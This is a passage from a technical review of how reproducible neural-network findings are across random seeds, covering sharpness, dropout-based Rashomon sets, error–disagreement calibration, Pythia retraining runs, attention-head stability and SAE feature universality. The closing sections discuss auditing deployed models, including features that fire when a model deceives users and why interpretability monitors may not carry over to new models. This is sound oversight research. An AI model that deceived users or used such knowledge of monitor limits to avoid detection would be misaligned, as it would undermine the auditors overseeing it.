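Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the radius. As it rose from 0 to 0.25, disagreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 28.2% to 8.9%, but relative flatness, a measure of sharpness, rose from 35 to 4,876. At a radius of 0.5, accuracy dropped and disagreement rose to 22.1%. In both studies, a larger radius made networks agree more, at least up to a point, but sharpness fell in one and rose in the other. Lu and colleagues measured the worst increase in loss nearby, which is close to what SAM trains a network to reduce,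 while the other measures capture different properties.

Lu and colleagues' theory suggests how SAM could increase agreement without finding a wider basin. They analyze a simple bowl-shaped loss that has the same curvature in every run. If a direction has curvature $\lambda$, each step of ordinary training with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With SAM at radius $\rho$, the factor is

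$$1 - \eta\lambda(1 + \rho\lambda)$$

For $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the factors are 0.90 for ordinary training and 0.85 for SAM. After 20 steps, 12% of the initial difference between two runs remains with ordinary training and 4% with SAM. The runs agree more with SAM because it removes more of the effect of their starting weights. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) also found that flatness does not fully explain the benefits of sharpness-minimizing algorithms. In some two-layer networks, these algorithms generalized well even though some of the flattest solutions did not.

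All these comparisons use averages for whole training conditions. An auditor with one network would need to know whether, among networks trained the same way, the flatter ones agree more with the rest. No published study appears to have tested this for sharpness, local volume or the local learning coefficient. Sharpness may also vary too little between seeds to be useful. Among the ten baseline ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of relative flatness was only about 7% of the mean, while adding augmentation and SAM raised the mean more than a hundredfold. Researchers could run a first test on those ten networks by correlating each one's sharpness with its average disagreement with the other nine.

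## Dropout and calibrated confidence as substitutes for retraining

Mason-Williams and colleagues had to train ten networks in every condition to measure how much the networks disagreed. Other researchers have tried to estimate disagreement from a single trained network. One method makes many slightly damaged copies of the network and compares their predictions. Another uses the network's error rate to calculate how often two runs should disagree.

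### Damaged copies of one network

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons in a network. Developers normally use it during training to discourage overfitting. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu et al., 2024) applies it to a network that has finished training. Each random selection gives a slightly different network, and making one takes far less compute than training.

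A copy that loses too many neurons makes poor predictions, so its disagreements with the original have little to do with retraining. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep only the copies that belong to the Rashomon set. This set contains every choice of weights $w$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the trained weights $w^*$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, w : L(w) \le L(w^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

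The number of copies that qualify depends on the dropout rate $p$, which is the chance of removing each weight. For a linear model, random removal raises the total squared error by an average of

$$p(1-p) \sum_i w_i^2 s_i$$

compared with shrinking every weight by the fraction $p$. Here $s_i$ is the sum of the squared values of input $i$ over the training data. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 at a rate of 1% and 0.09 at 10%, so a low rate keeps most copies close to the original loss. Hsu and colleagues also tried Gaussian dropout, which multiplies weights by random numbers centered on 1 instead of removing them.

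They tested both versions on six datasets of numerical records, three financial and three medical, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. They made 100 copies at each dropout setting, and accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. They later repeated the experiment on two image datasets with much larger networks. Gaussian dropout was faster than retraining in every case:

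| Data and network | Retraining, seconds per model | Gaussian dropout, seconds per model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, one hidden layer | 0.11 | 0.0038 | 29× |
| Adult Income, one hidden layer | 19.35 | 0.063 | 306× |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 485 | 4.1 | 118× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 3,985 | 1.3 | 3,019× |

The researchers compared the methods on several measures of conflict. One is ambiguity, the share of test examples that at least one model in the set labels differently from the original model. Another is the viable prediction range, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that models in the set assign to the same example.

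On the numerical records, dropout usually found more conflict than retraining. On two of the datasets, about bank customers and mammograms, retraining found almost none. Hsu and colleagues count the extra conflict in favor of dropout, because a sample of models can only underestimate the conflict in the whole Rashomon set. But the set includes models that training may never produce, so an auditor who uses dropout to predict the effects of retraining may expect label changes that retraining rarely causes.

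The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the seed, because the researchers stopped the retrained networks early to get a range of losses. On the bank data, for example, the original network trained for 100 epochs and the retrained ones for between one and nine.

On the image datasets, however, retraining found more conflict than dropout. Hsu and colleagues explain that large networks have many separate minima, and that dropout only reaches models close to the one it starts from. Combining the methods increased the share of CIFAR-10 images whose viable prediction range reached 0.5 from about 20%, with 100 dropout copies of a single network, to about 50%, with 20 copies of each of five retrained networks.

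The amount of conflict also depends on settings that the auditor must choose. Using a dropout rate of 4% on a credit-approval dataset, the researchers measured how much each applicant's predicted probability varied between copies. At the 80th percentile of applicants, the variance was 0.0021 across all copies but only 0.0001 across those in the Rashomon set. An auditor would need some retrained networks to find out which settings give a realistic amount of conflict.

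Dropout could still be useful if it produced the most conflict on the inputs whose labels change after retraining. Hsu and colleagues did not test this. They scored each method by how much conflict it found, not by whether it found conflict on the same inputs as retraining.

### Why copies differ less than new runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, had already studied how copies of one image classifier differ from independently seeded classifiers. They made the copies by applying dropout, by moving the weights in random directions, and by drawing new weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the weights from the last stages of training. All four methods stay close to one solution, as do the curvature-based perturbations used in local ensembles.

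Fort and colleagues plotted each copy's accuracy against its disagreement with the original network, divided by its error rate. Independently seeded networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any kind of copy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks. This fits the later finding by Hsu and colleagues that dropout fell behind retraining only on images.

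Fort and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with unfamiliar images of house numbers, and measured how far the networks' predicted probabilities diverged. The average divergence was 0.384 between independent runs, 0.155 between copies moved in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two bell-curve methods. The paper gives no figure for dropout.

A simple model from the paper helps explain the gap. Suppose a network labels 90% of images correctly in a ten-class task, and a copy differs from it only through random label changes. Most of those changes affect images that the original labeled correctly, so they tend to lower accuracy. A copy with 89% accuracy would disagree with the original on only 1.1% of images. Two networks with unrelated mistakes could both be 90% accurate and disagree on 18.9%. Real copies and retrained networks fall between these limits. Restricting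 copies to the Rashomon set limits how much accuracy they can lose, which tends to limit how much they can disagree.

Dropout on a finished network also skips the training process, where tiny differences grow into large ones. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* shows how strong this effect is. On ordinary processors, classifiers with different initial weights and data orders disagreed on 8.0% of CIFAR-10 images, and fixing both eliminated the disagreement. On graphics processors, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable, classifiers still disagreed on 3.7% of images with both fixed.

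### Why disagreement can equal error

The second method needs no copies. It relies on a link between disagreement and error that Jiang and colleagues proved for calibrated ensembles. The proof takes only a few steps with two classes.

Imagine training a very large number of networks, and let $q$ be the share of them that predict class 1 for a particular input. Two networks drawn at random disagree if one predicts class 1 and the other predicts class 0. The probability of this is

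$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same vote share $q$, a fraction $q$ really belong to class 1. On those inputs, a random network is wrong with probability $1-q$. On the remaining fraction $1-q$, it is wrong with probability $q$. The expected error for the group is therefore

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

which is the same as the expected disagreement. Averaging over all vote shares gives

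$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \mathbb{E}[2q(1-q)]$$

For example, take 100 inputs for which 80% of networks predict class 1:

| True class | Inputs | Chance that a network is wrong | Expected errors | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20% | 16 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 6.4 |
| Total | 100 | – | 32 | 32 |

Total disagreement matches total error, even though networks disagree more often than they are wrong on the first 80 inputs and less often on the other 20. Jiang and colleagues note that real test sets also contain many inputs of both types, and that the differences nearly cancel.

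A network's test error can be estimated without labels by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree. An auditor with one network and a labeled test set can do the reverse, using the test error to estimate how often a retrained network would disagree with the original. If the network is wrong on 8% of test inputs, a retrained network should disagree with it on about 8%.

Jiang and colleagues checked the equality with 100 ResNet18 networks in each of four conditions, all trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

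| What varied between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When only the initial weights or the data order changed, the error rate overestimated disagreement by about a tenth.

### How much accuracy varies between runs

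The same reasoning predicts how much a network's test accuracy will change after retraining. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) derives a formula for this change in tasks with two classes.

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs get test example $i$ wrong, and that a run's mistakes on different examples are independent. The number of mistakes then behaves like the result of $n$ biased coin flips, and the variance of the test error is

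$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1 - \varepsilon_i)$$

With two classes, $\varepsilon_i$ is either $q$ or $1-q$, so each term equals $q(1-q)$. This is half the disagreement rate on that example. If the ensemble is calibrated, the average of $2q(1-q)$ is the expected error, so the average term is half the expected error, and

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

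Jordan's full theorem requires calibration but not independent mistakes. It adds a second term, usually small, for real differences in quality between runs, meaning differences that would remain with unlimited test data.

For a network with 8% error on 10,000 examples, the variance is $0.08 / 20{,}000 = 0.000004$, so the standard deviation is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The common assumption that every example has the same 8% chance of error gives a higher standard deviation, 0.27 points.

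Such a small spread can hide a lot of disagreement. Two runs with 8% error should disagree on about 800 of the 10,000 examples. In a two-class task, exactly one of them is right on each of these, so the gap between their scores is like the gap between heads and tails in 800 coin flips. The standard deviation of that gap is $\sqrt{800}$, or about 28 correct answers.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks. With more than two classes, the theory gives only a lower limit of $\text{error}/(nk)$, where $k$ is the number of classes.

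Jordan also trained 60,000 networks on the ordinary ten-class version of CIFAR-10. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but real differences in quality accounted for only about 0.03. As a result, the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half.

### Where the totals go wrong

The match between error and disagreement is not reliable, even on ordinary test images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* gives both figures for standard image classifiers on five datasets. Each figure is an average over ten runs that differed in initial weights, data order and random changes to the training images:

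| Dataset | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

The error rate is a good estimate of disagreement between networks for the first three datasets, but it is about 58% too high for ImageNet and 45% too high for iNaturalist. When disagreement is lower than error, the vote shares are overconfident, because the networks make the same mistakes more often than they would if they were calibrated. For instance, a label chosen by 90% of networks may be right only 80% of the time.

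Training methods can also change disagreement while barely affecting error. The same researchers tried co-distillation, which trains two networks together, penalizes differences between their predicted probabilities, and keeps one of them. Disagreement between networks kept from separate runs fell from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet, while error fell only from 24.0% to 23.3%. Jordan found a similar mismatch between accuracy and its variance across runs. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training data each lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times as large without augmentation.

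In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) question how useful the theory is in practice. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that the ensemble was less well calibrated on images where its members disagreed more. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from another source. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues' method is circular, because it is meant to estimate error without labels, but confirming that the ensemble is calibrated requires labels.

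An auditor who uses the result in reverse has the labels, but checking the calibration of an ensemble requires retraining the network, which the auditor wanted to avoid. Calibrating the single network does not help, because the theorem concerns the votes of many runs.

Kirsch and Gal also found that as disagreement rose, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off even though calibration kept getting worse. The equality between the two therefore seems to hold better than the theory can explain. This makes it useful as a rule of thumb but hard to trust in a new setting.

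The rule that disagreement matches error can fail on new types of data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, error and disagreement roughly matched in all but three of the twelve combinations. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

Jordan's formula has a similar weakness, because real differences in quality between runs can be large. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, these differences had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches. Unstable training also increases them. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a two-class sentence-pair task, and the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger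 one. An auditor with a single run of the larger model could not have used the formula to detect this variation.

### Which predictions will change

Even a perfect estimate of total disagreement does not identify the inputs whose predicted labels will change. An auditor who has the correct labels can start with the inputs the network got wrong. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, a second CIFAR-10 network gave a different label to 54% of the images that the first got wrong, but to 2.6% of those it got right. On ImageNet, the figures were 45% and 5.9%.

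We can calculate an AUROC from these percentages for a simple diagnostic that predicts a change whenever the first network is wrong. Counting ties as half, it is about 0.77 on both datasets. When labels are available, a more complicated diagnostic needs to beat this to be worth using. But most inputs in everyday use have no labels, and the simple diagnostic misses changed predictions that were originally right, which made up about 43% of all changes on CIFAR-10.

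Without labels, the network's confidence is the obvious alternative, measured by the gap between its two highest probabilities. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves that two networks can give different labels only if their probabilities differ by enough to close this gap. In a two-class task, if a network gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95, a retrained network will choose the other label only if that probability falls by more than 0.45. If the first probability is 0.55, a drop of just over 0.05 is enough.

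This argument depends on how far the probabilities move between runs as well as on confidence, and a single run does not show that movement. The two can also change independently. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed ImageNet classifiers toward more confident predictions, disagreement fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%, while calibration error rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. Co-distillation reduced disagreement much more, even though it made the networks less confident. An auditor therefore cannot use average confidence to compare the reproducibility of networks trained in different ways. Confidence may still rank inputs well within one network, but the paper does not report an AUROC for this.

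Confidence also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal show that the equality between error and disagreement holds for a single calibrated network, but "disagreement" here means the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's own probabilities differ, not disagreement between separate runs.

Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain scan have a disease, and that every retrained network correctly gives a probability of 0.7. Two labels drawn independently from this probability would differ 42% of the time. But each network outputs the more likely label, so every run would predict the disease for all of these patients. The uncertainty comes from differences between patients with the same scan, and retraining does not affect it.

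The distinction matters most when a prediction affects one person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical diagnosis, cites the equality between error and disagreement but warns that relying on any single model leaves some patients with results that depend on the random seed. A hospital could know from its model's error rate that retraining with a different seed would change about 8% of results, but it would not know which patients would be affected.

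Recent guidance still relies on retraining to find these cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models while varying each source of randomness in a controlled way, then comparing individual predictions and treating inputs with substantial disagreement as uncertain. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also uses a set of similarly accurate models. One of its measures compares the models' predictions on random points near an input with a reference model's prediction on that input. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) instead looks for ways to make independently trained models agree without any coordination when they are used.

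## Language models retrained from new seeds: features, attention heads and outputs

Researchers have tested most diagnostics for SAE features and circuits on a single frozen language model. Retraining the language model is a harder test, because a new seed changes the activations that SAEs and circuit searches take as input. Much of the work on retrained models uses one public set of Pythia models.

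### Fifty Pythia runs and two outliers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine new training runs of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, this makes fifty runs, each with 154 saved checkpoints. All of them learned from the same 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training code shuffled documents and joined them into sequences, so no two runs of the same size saw quite the same examples. EleutherAI, the organization behind Pythia, also offers versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their initial weights, which researchers could use to separate the two causes.

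Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original model using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 after 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, $p_e$ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

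The researchers also measured self-consistency, the agreement between a run's final answers and its own answers at earlier checkpoints. An auditor with saved checkpoints could compute this from a single run. Self-consistency kept rising until the end of training, while agreement between runs stayed flat. So even when a run's answers have stopped changing, another run may give different ones. Self-consistency might still help rank individual questions by how likely their answers are to replicate, but the paper does not compare the two measures question by question.

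Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. An auditor can check for spikes in the log of a single run, but two cases at one model size are not much evidence that spikes reliably identify bad runs.

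van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs in the weights. They computed statistics such as the size and variance of the weights at every checkpoint, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to earlier ones. They left the usual path long before their test scores dropped.

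This has limited use as a warning. The researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably. They also standardized each statistic against the other runs of the same size, which an auditor with one run cannot do. However, states learned from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models worked almost as well on the largest model, so runs of small models might show what normal training looks like.

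The accuracy of the prediction also depends heavily on the outliers. The number of checkpoints in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores among the ten largest models, but the paper's fitted values suggest that seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of that variation. At the smaller sizes, the counts explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% of the variation. With ten runs and four counts that can vary freely, counts unrelated to the scores would explain about 44% on average. The weight statistics may therefore detect a failed run without explaining the ordinary differences between successful ones.

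### How far next-token predictions diverge

Multiple-choice answers reveal only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that retrained Pythia models give to the next token. For a context $c$, the divergence between runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is

$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_s p_\theta(s \mid c) \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}$$

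where the sum covers every token $s$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the runs give identical probabilities. If one run gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in a held-out sample of text.

Divergence did not simply shrink as the models improved. It went through four phases:

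| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nearly constant | Almost nothing, so all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | To use the context better, including by copying repeated text |

The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started. Larger models reconverged faster. The result for the 410-million-parameter model may understate this, because Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, one of the two outliers.

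The loss on held-out text fell almost throughout, even while the runs' predictions were diverging, because two runs can improve by different amounts. Suppose both initially give the correct next word a probability of 0.1, and later one gives it 0.5 and the other 0.3. Both have improved, but their predictions now differ. A falling loss in one run therefore does not show that its predictions are becoming more reproducible.

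How closely runs appear to agree also depends on the measure. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed the loss on a million tokens across five runs and found that sudden rises and falls on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent. But runs can have high loss on the same tokens and still spread their probability over different alternatives. Fehlauer and colleagues also point out that two models that have learned only word frequencies could have almost perfectly correlated losses even if one model's predictions are much more confident than the other's.

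### Token frequency as a diagnostic

By the end of training, the runs agreed much more about frequent tokens than about rare ones. On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training. They also agreed more about function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because function words are common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together, and frequency still had an effect.

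Frequency is a convenient diagnostic because it requires only a word count, but it can mislead. These results are averages over groups of tokens, and divergence varied widely between contexts late in training. In the paper's examples, the tokens with the lowest divergence include "isexual" and "oration", which are uncommon but follow letters that leave few other possibilities. Their divergence was about 0.06 and 0.05, compared with 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking and 2.87 for "LEY", the highest.

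An auditor also has to know which token to count. Fehlauer and colleagues used the token that came next in existing text. For text a model has yet to generate, the auditor would have to use the model's own prediction, and another run might predict a different token.

The model's confidence takes context into account, but it seems to help predict agreement between runs only when it is high. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for a trained model to predict. Once the probability given to the actual token fell below about one half, agreement changed little as the probability fell further. Frequency and confidence could both identify predictions that are likely to replicate, but the paper does not report how accurately either would rank individual predictions.

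### Attention heads that form on time but in different places

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its attention pattern shows how much weight it gives each earlier token. One of the simplest patterns is attending to the token immediately before. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott tracked this pattern in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size, using sentences from short stories.

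Previous-token heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, at around 1,000 training steps. Trott recorded the strongest previous-token attention of any head at 16 checkpoints in each run. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. Such high correlations are easier to get than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise sharply at about the same step will be highly correlated. They also show only that every run develops at least one previous-token head, not that a particular head recurs.

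The heads' location was much less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found the same split for heads that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word ("marinated" or "friendly") was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, but it always developed mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

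Rivière and Trott also disabled two layer-3 heads in the original 14-million-parameter model, which made it noticeably worse at telling the meanings apart. Disabling two other heads in the same layer did less damage. These results support the conclusion that layer 3 handles ambiguous words in this copy. Roughly half of the retrained copies seem to use a different layer, however, so an auditor with only the original model might reasonably draw a conclusion that may not hold for the others. The researchers compared only attention patterns across seeds, so it is unclear whether the corresponding heads matter as much in the other runs.

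In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict which attention heads replicate across runs. They trained 26 types of small transformer, running each two-, four- and eight-layer type 50 times and each 12-layer type five times. To score a head, they compared its attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another run and kept the highest average cosine similarity over a set of prompts. They then averaged these highest values over all the other runs.

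Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average stability score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. An auditor can read a head's depth from a single model, so depth is an easy diagnostic to use. Less stable heads also tended to have large query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and attention patterns unlike those of other heads in the layer.

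The last result resembles neighbor crowding in SAEs, where features with close neighbors are more likely to recur. However, Bali and colleagues' scoring method could produce this result even if no particular head recurs. If all the heads in a layer attend to similar tokens, any of them will be a good match for any head in another run. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for a similar problem in neurons by subtracting the match with a random mixture of neurons, but Bali and colleagues' score has no such correction. Longer prompts, which give heads more ways to differ, lowered the scores sharply.

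The link with query weights is also weaker than it appears, because it is based on layer averages. An eight-layer model provides only eight points, and both quantities change with depth. There is some evidence that the link is causal, since training with AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in accuracy. For neurons, by contrast, larger weights went with better replication, so a sign that predicts replication for one type of structure may predict the opposite for another.

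In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to hurt the model more than removing a stable one, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. An auditor who looked only at layers with stable heads could therefore miss important heads. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every head and neuron adds its output, was more stable than the heads themselves. They measured this with a similarity score that ignores rotations, a property that matters when comparing SAE features.

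### SAE features in rotated coordinates

When researchers retrain only an SAE, both dictionaries describe the same activations, so a high cosine between two decoder vectors means that they point in nearly the same direction in a shared space. Retraining the language model removes that shared space. Suppose the second model's activations are rotated by 90 degrees relative to the first's, so that a concept along (1, 0) in the first model lies along (0, 1) in the second. The cosine between the two directions is 0, even though both models learned the concept.

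In May 2026, McCann tested whether SAEs work across nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one model usually failed on the activations of another, and from the third layer onward its reconstruction was always worse than predicting the average activation. Yet the features seemed to replicate very well by the usual measure. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of them had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91–0.93.

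McCann then looked for a rotation that would line up the two models. Let each row of $A$ contain one model's activations on a token, and each row of $A'$ the other model's activations on the same token. The best rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|A' Q - A\|^2$$

A standard formula finds $R$ from a single batch of text. Applying it to the second model's activations before running the first model's SAE changed the results considerably:

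| Measure on Pythia-70M | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the activations | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's firing in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

The ranges cover different layers. McCann concludes that SAE features are universal up to a rotation. The first row supports this, but the other two suggest a weaker conclusion, because at most about half of the features fired in a similar pattern even after the correction.

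Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that individual features carry over. In a much smaller model trained on bracket sequences, McCann gave an SAE random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations, and the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well needs only roughly the right overall spread in its input, not the right concepts, and a rotation alone could restore that spread.

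The high decoder cosines are puzzling if the models are rotated at random. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, randomly rotating one of two identical dictionaries should reduce their average best match to below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same weights and stayed close to them. McCann does not say whether the initial weights were shared, but the SAEs trained on only about 65,000 tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia. If this explanation is right, the cosines of 0.9 reflect the common starting point and not shared features.

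Raw decoder cosine cannot show whether a feature replicates in a retrained language model. A low value may mean only that the coordinates differ, and a high value can occur even when the SAE does not work on the other model. Researchers can fit a rotation before computing the cosine, or compare when features fire on the same text, which does not depend on coordinates. Neighbor crowding does not change under rotation, so it avoids the coordinate problem, but the evidence for it comes from frozen language models.

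The same problem affects steering vectors. McCann built three on one Pythia-70M model, and applying them to the other models changed the output 1.8–10 times as much as in the original. Rotating the vectors first should help, but McCann lists this only as a prediction in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the paper. McCann also asks there for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are completely random, and notes that nobody has tried the method on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

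### Capabilities with two peaks

For some capabilities, retrained models fall into separate groups rather than varying around a typical score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. This example has only one such verb, so a model could learn from it either to move the main verb of the sentence, which is the correct rule in English, or to move the first verb.

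The question examples in the training data fit both rules. The test sentences contained more than one candidate verb, so a model that had learned the correct rule would score 100% and one that had learned the other rule would score 0%. When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that favored the correct rule, most six-layer models scored about 100%, but some scored about 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently.

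Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Full retraining would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies of the model, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with new random weights, and continued training. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, one group of copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the other group scored at or above the chance level of 25%. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 learned the format. The copies shared most of their initial weights, so they only approximate independent runs.

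The distribution of loss on the test answers also had more than one peak, so the two groups were not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. The distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so a developer might see nothing unusual in the training loss of a model that had failed to learn the skill.

A score from one run cannot reveal a second peak, because it comes from only one of them. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all runs learn the wrong rule. A single run that scores 100% has probability $1-q$, which is high if $q$ is 1% and still 50% if half of all runs fail. More test questions make that run's score more precise, but provide no information about $q$. More runs do, since the probability that $n$ independent runs all learn the correct rule is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible:

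| Runs, all with the correct rule | Largest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 4% |

Results from models of other sizes may hint at whether runs from different seeds fall into a lower and a higher group. Zhao and colleagues argue that when a capability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, the probability of success may have been rising gradually while the single run at each size switched from the lower group to the higher one. A sudden jump or an uneven curve is therefore a reason to suspect two groups near that size, although it does not show which group a new run would join.

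The same reasoning applies to behavior that matters for alignment. If a harmful rule and a harmless one fit the training data equally well, finding no harmful behavior in one model would not show how often training produces the harmful rule. But results can also vary widely between runs because the test is poor. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied considerably between Pythia seeds, and they attribute this to small or low-quality benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Researchers could check this by splitting each benchmark in half, as Jordan did with test images, and seeing whether the same runs look most biased on both halves.

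## How far an audit budget could rely on single-run diagnostics

An auditor usually has to judge one model that a company has deployed or plans to deploy. A rule that model has learned can cause harm even if no other seed would have produced it. An auditor who finds a feature that fires when the model deceives a user therefore shouldn't dismiss it because a diagnostic rates it as unstable.

A better test is to intervene on the model itself, which doesn't require a second training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests three checks for a feature: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects only that concept.

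### When an auditor needs replication

Replication matters more when the auditor wants to claim that a feature belongs to the model and is not an artifact of the SAE. The auditor can test this by retraining the SAE on the frozen model.

Replication also matters when an auditor reports finding nothing. Suppose each SAE independently has a 50% chance of learning a feature for some dangerous concept. An auditor would miss the concept half the time with one SAE, but only about 6% of the time with four. Unstable features are then a reason to train more SAEs, since each new one may contain features the others lack.

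Carrying a finding over to the next model is harder. Developers replace their models often, and a monitor built on one model's features stays useful only if the new model learns similar features. Retraining the SAE on the same model provides no evidence about whether it will.

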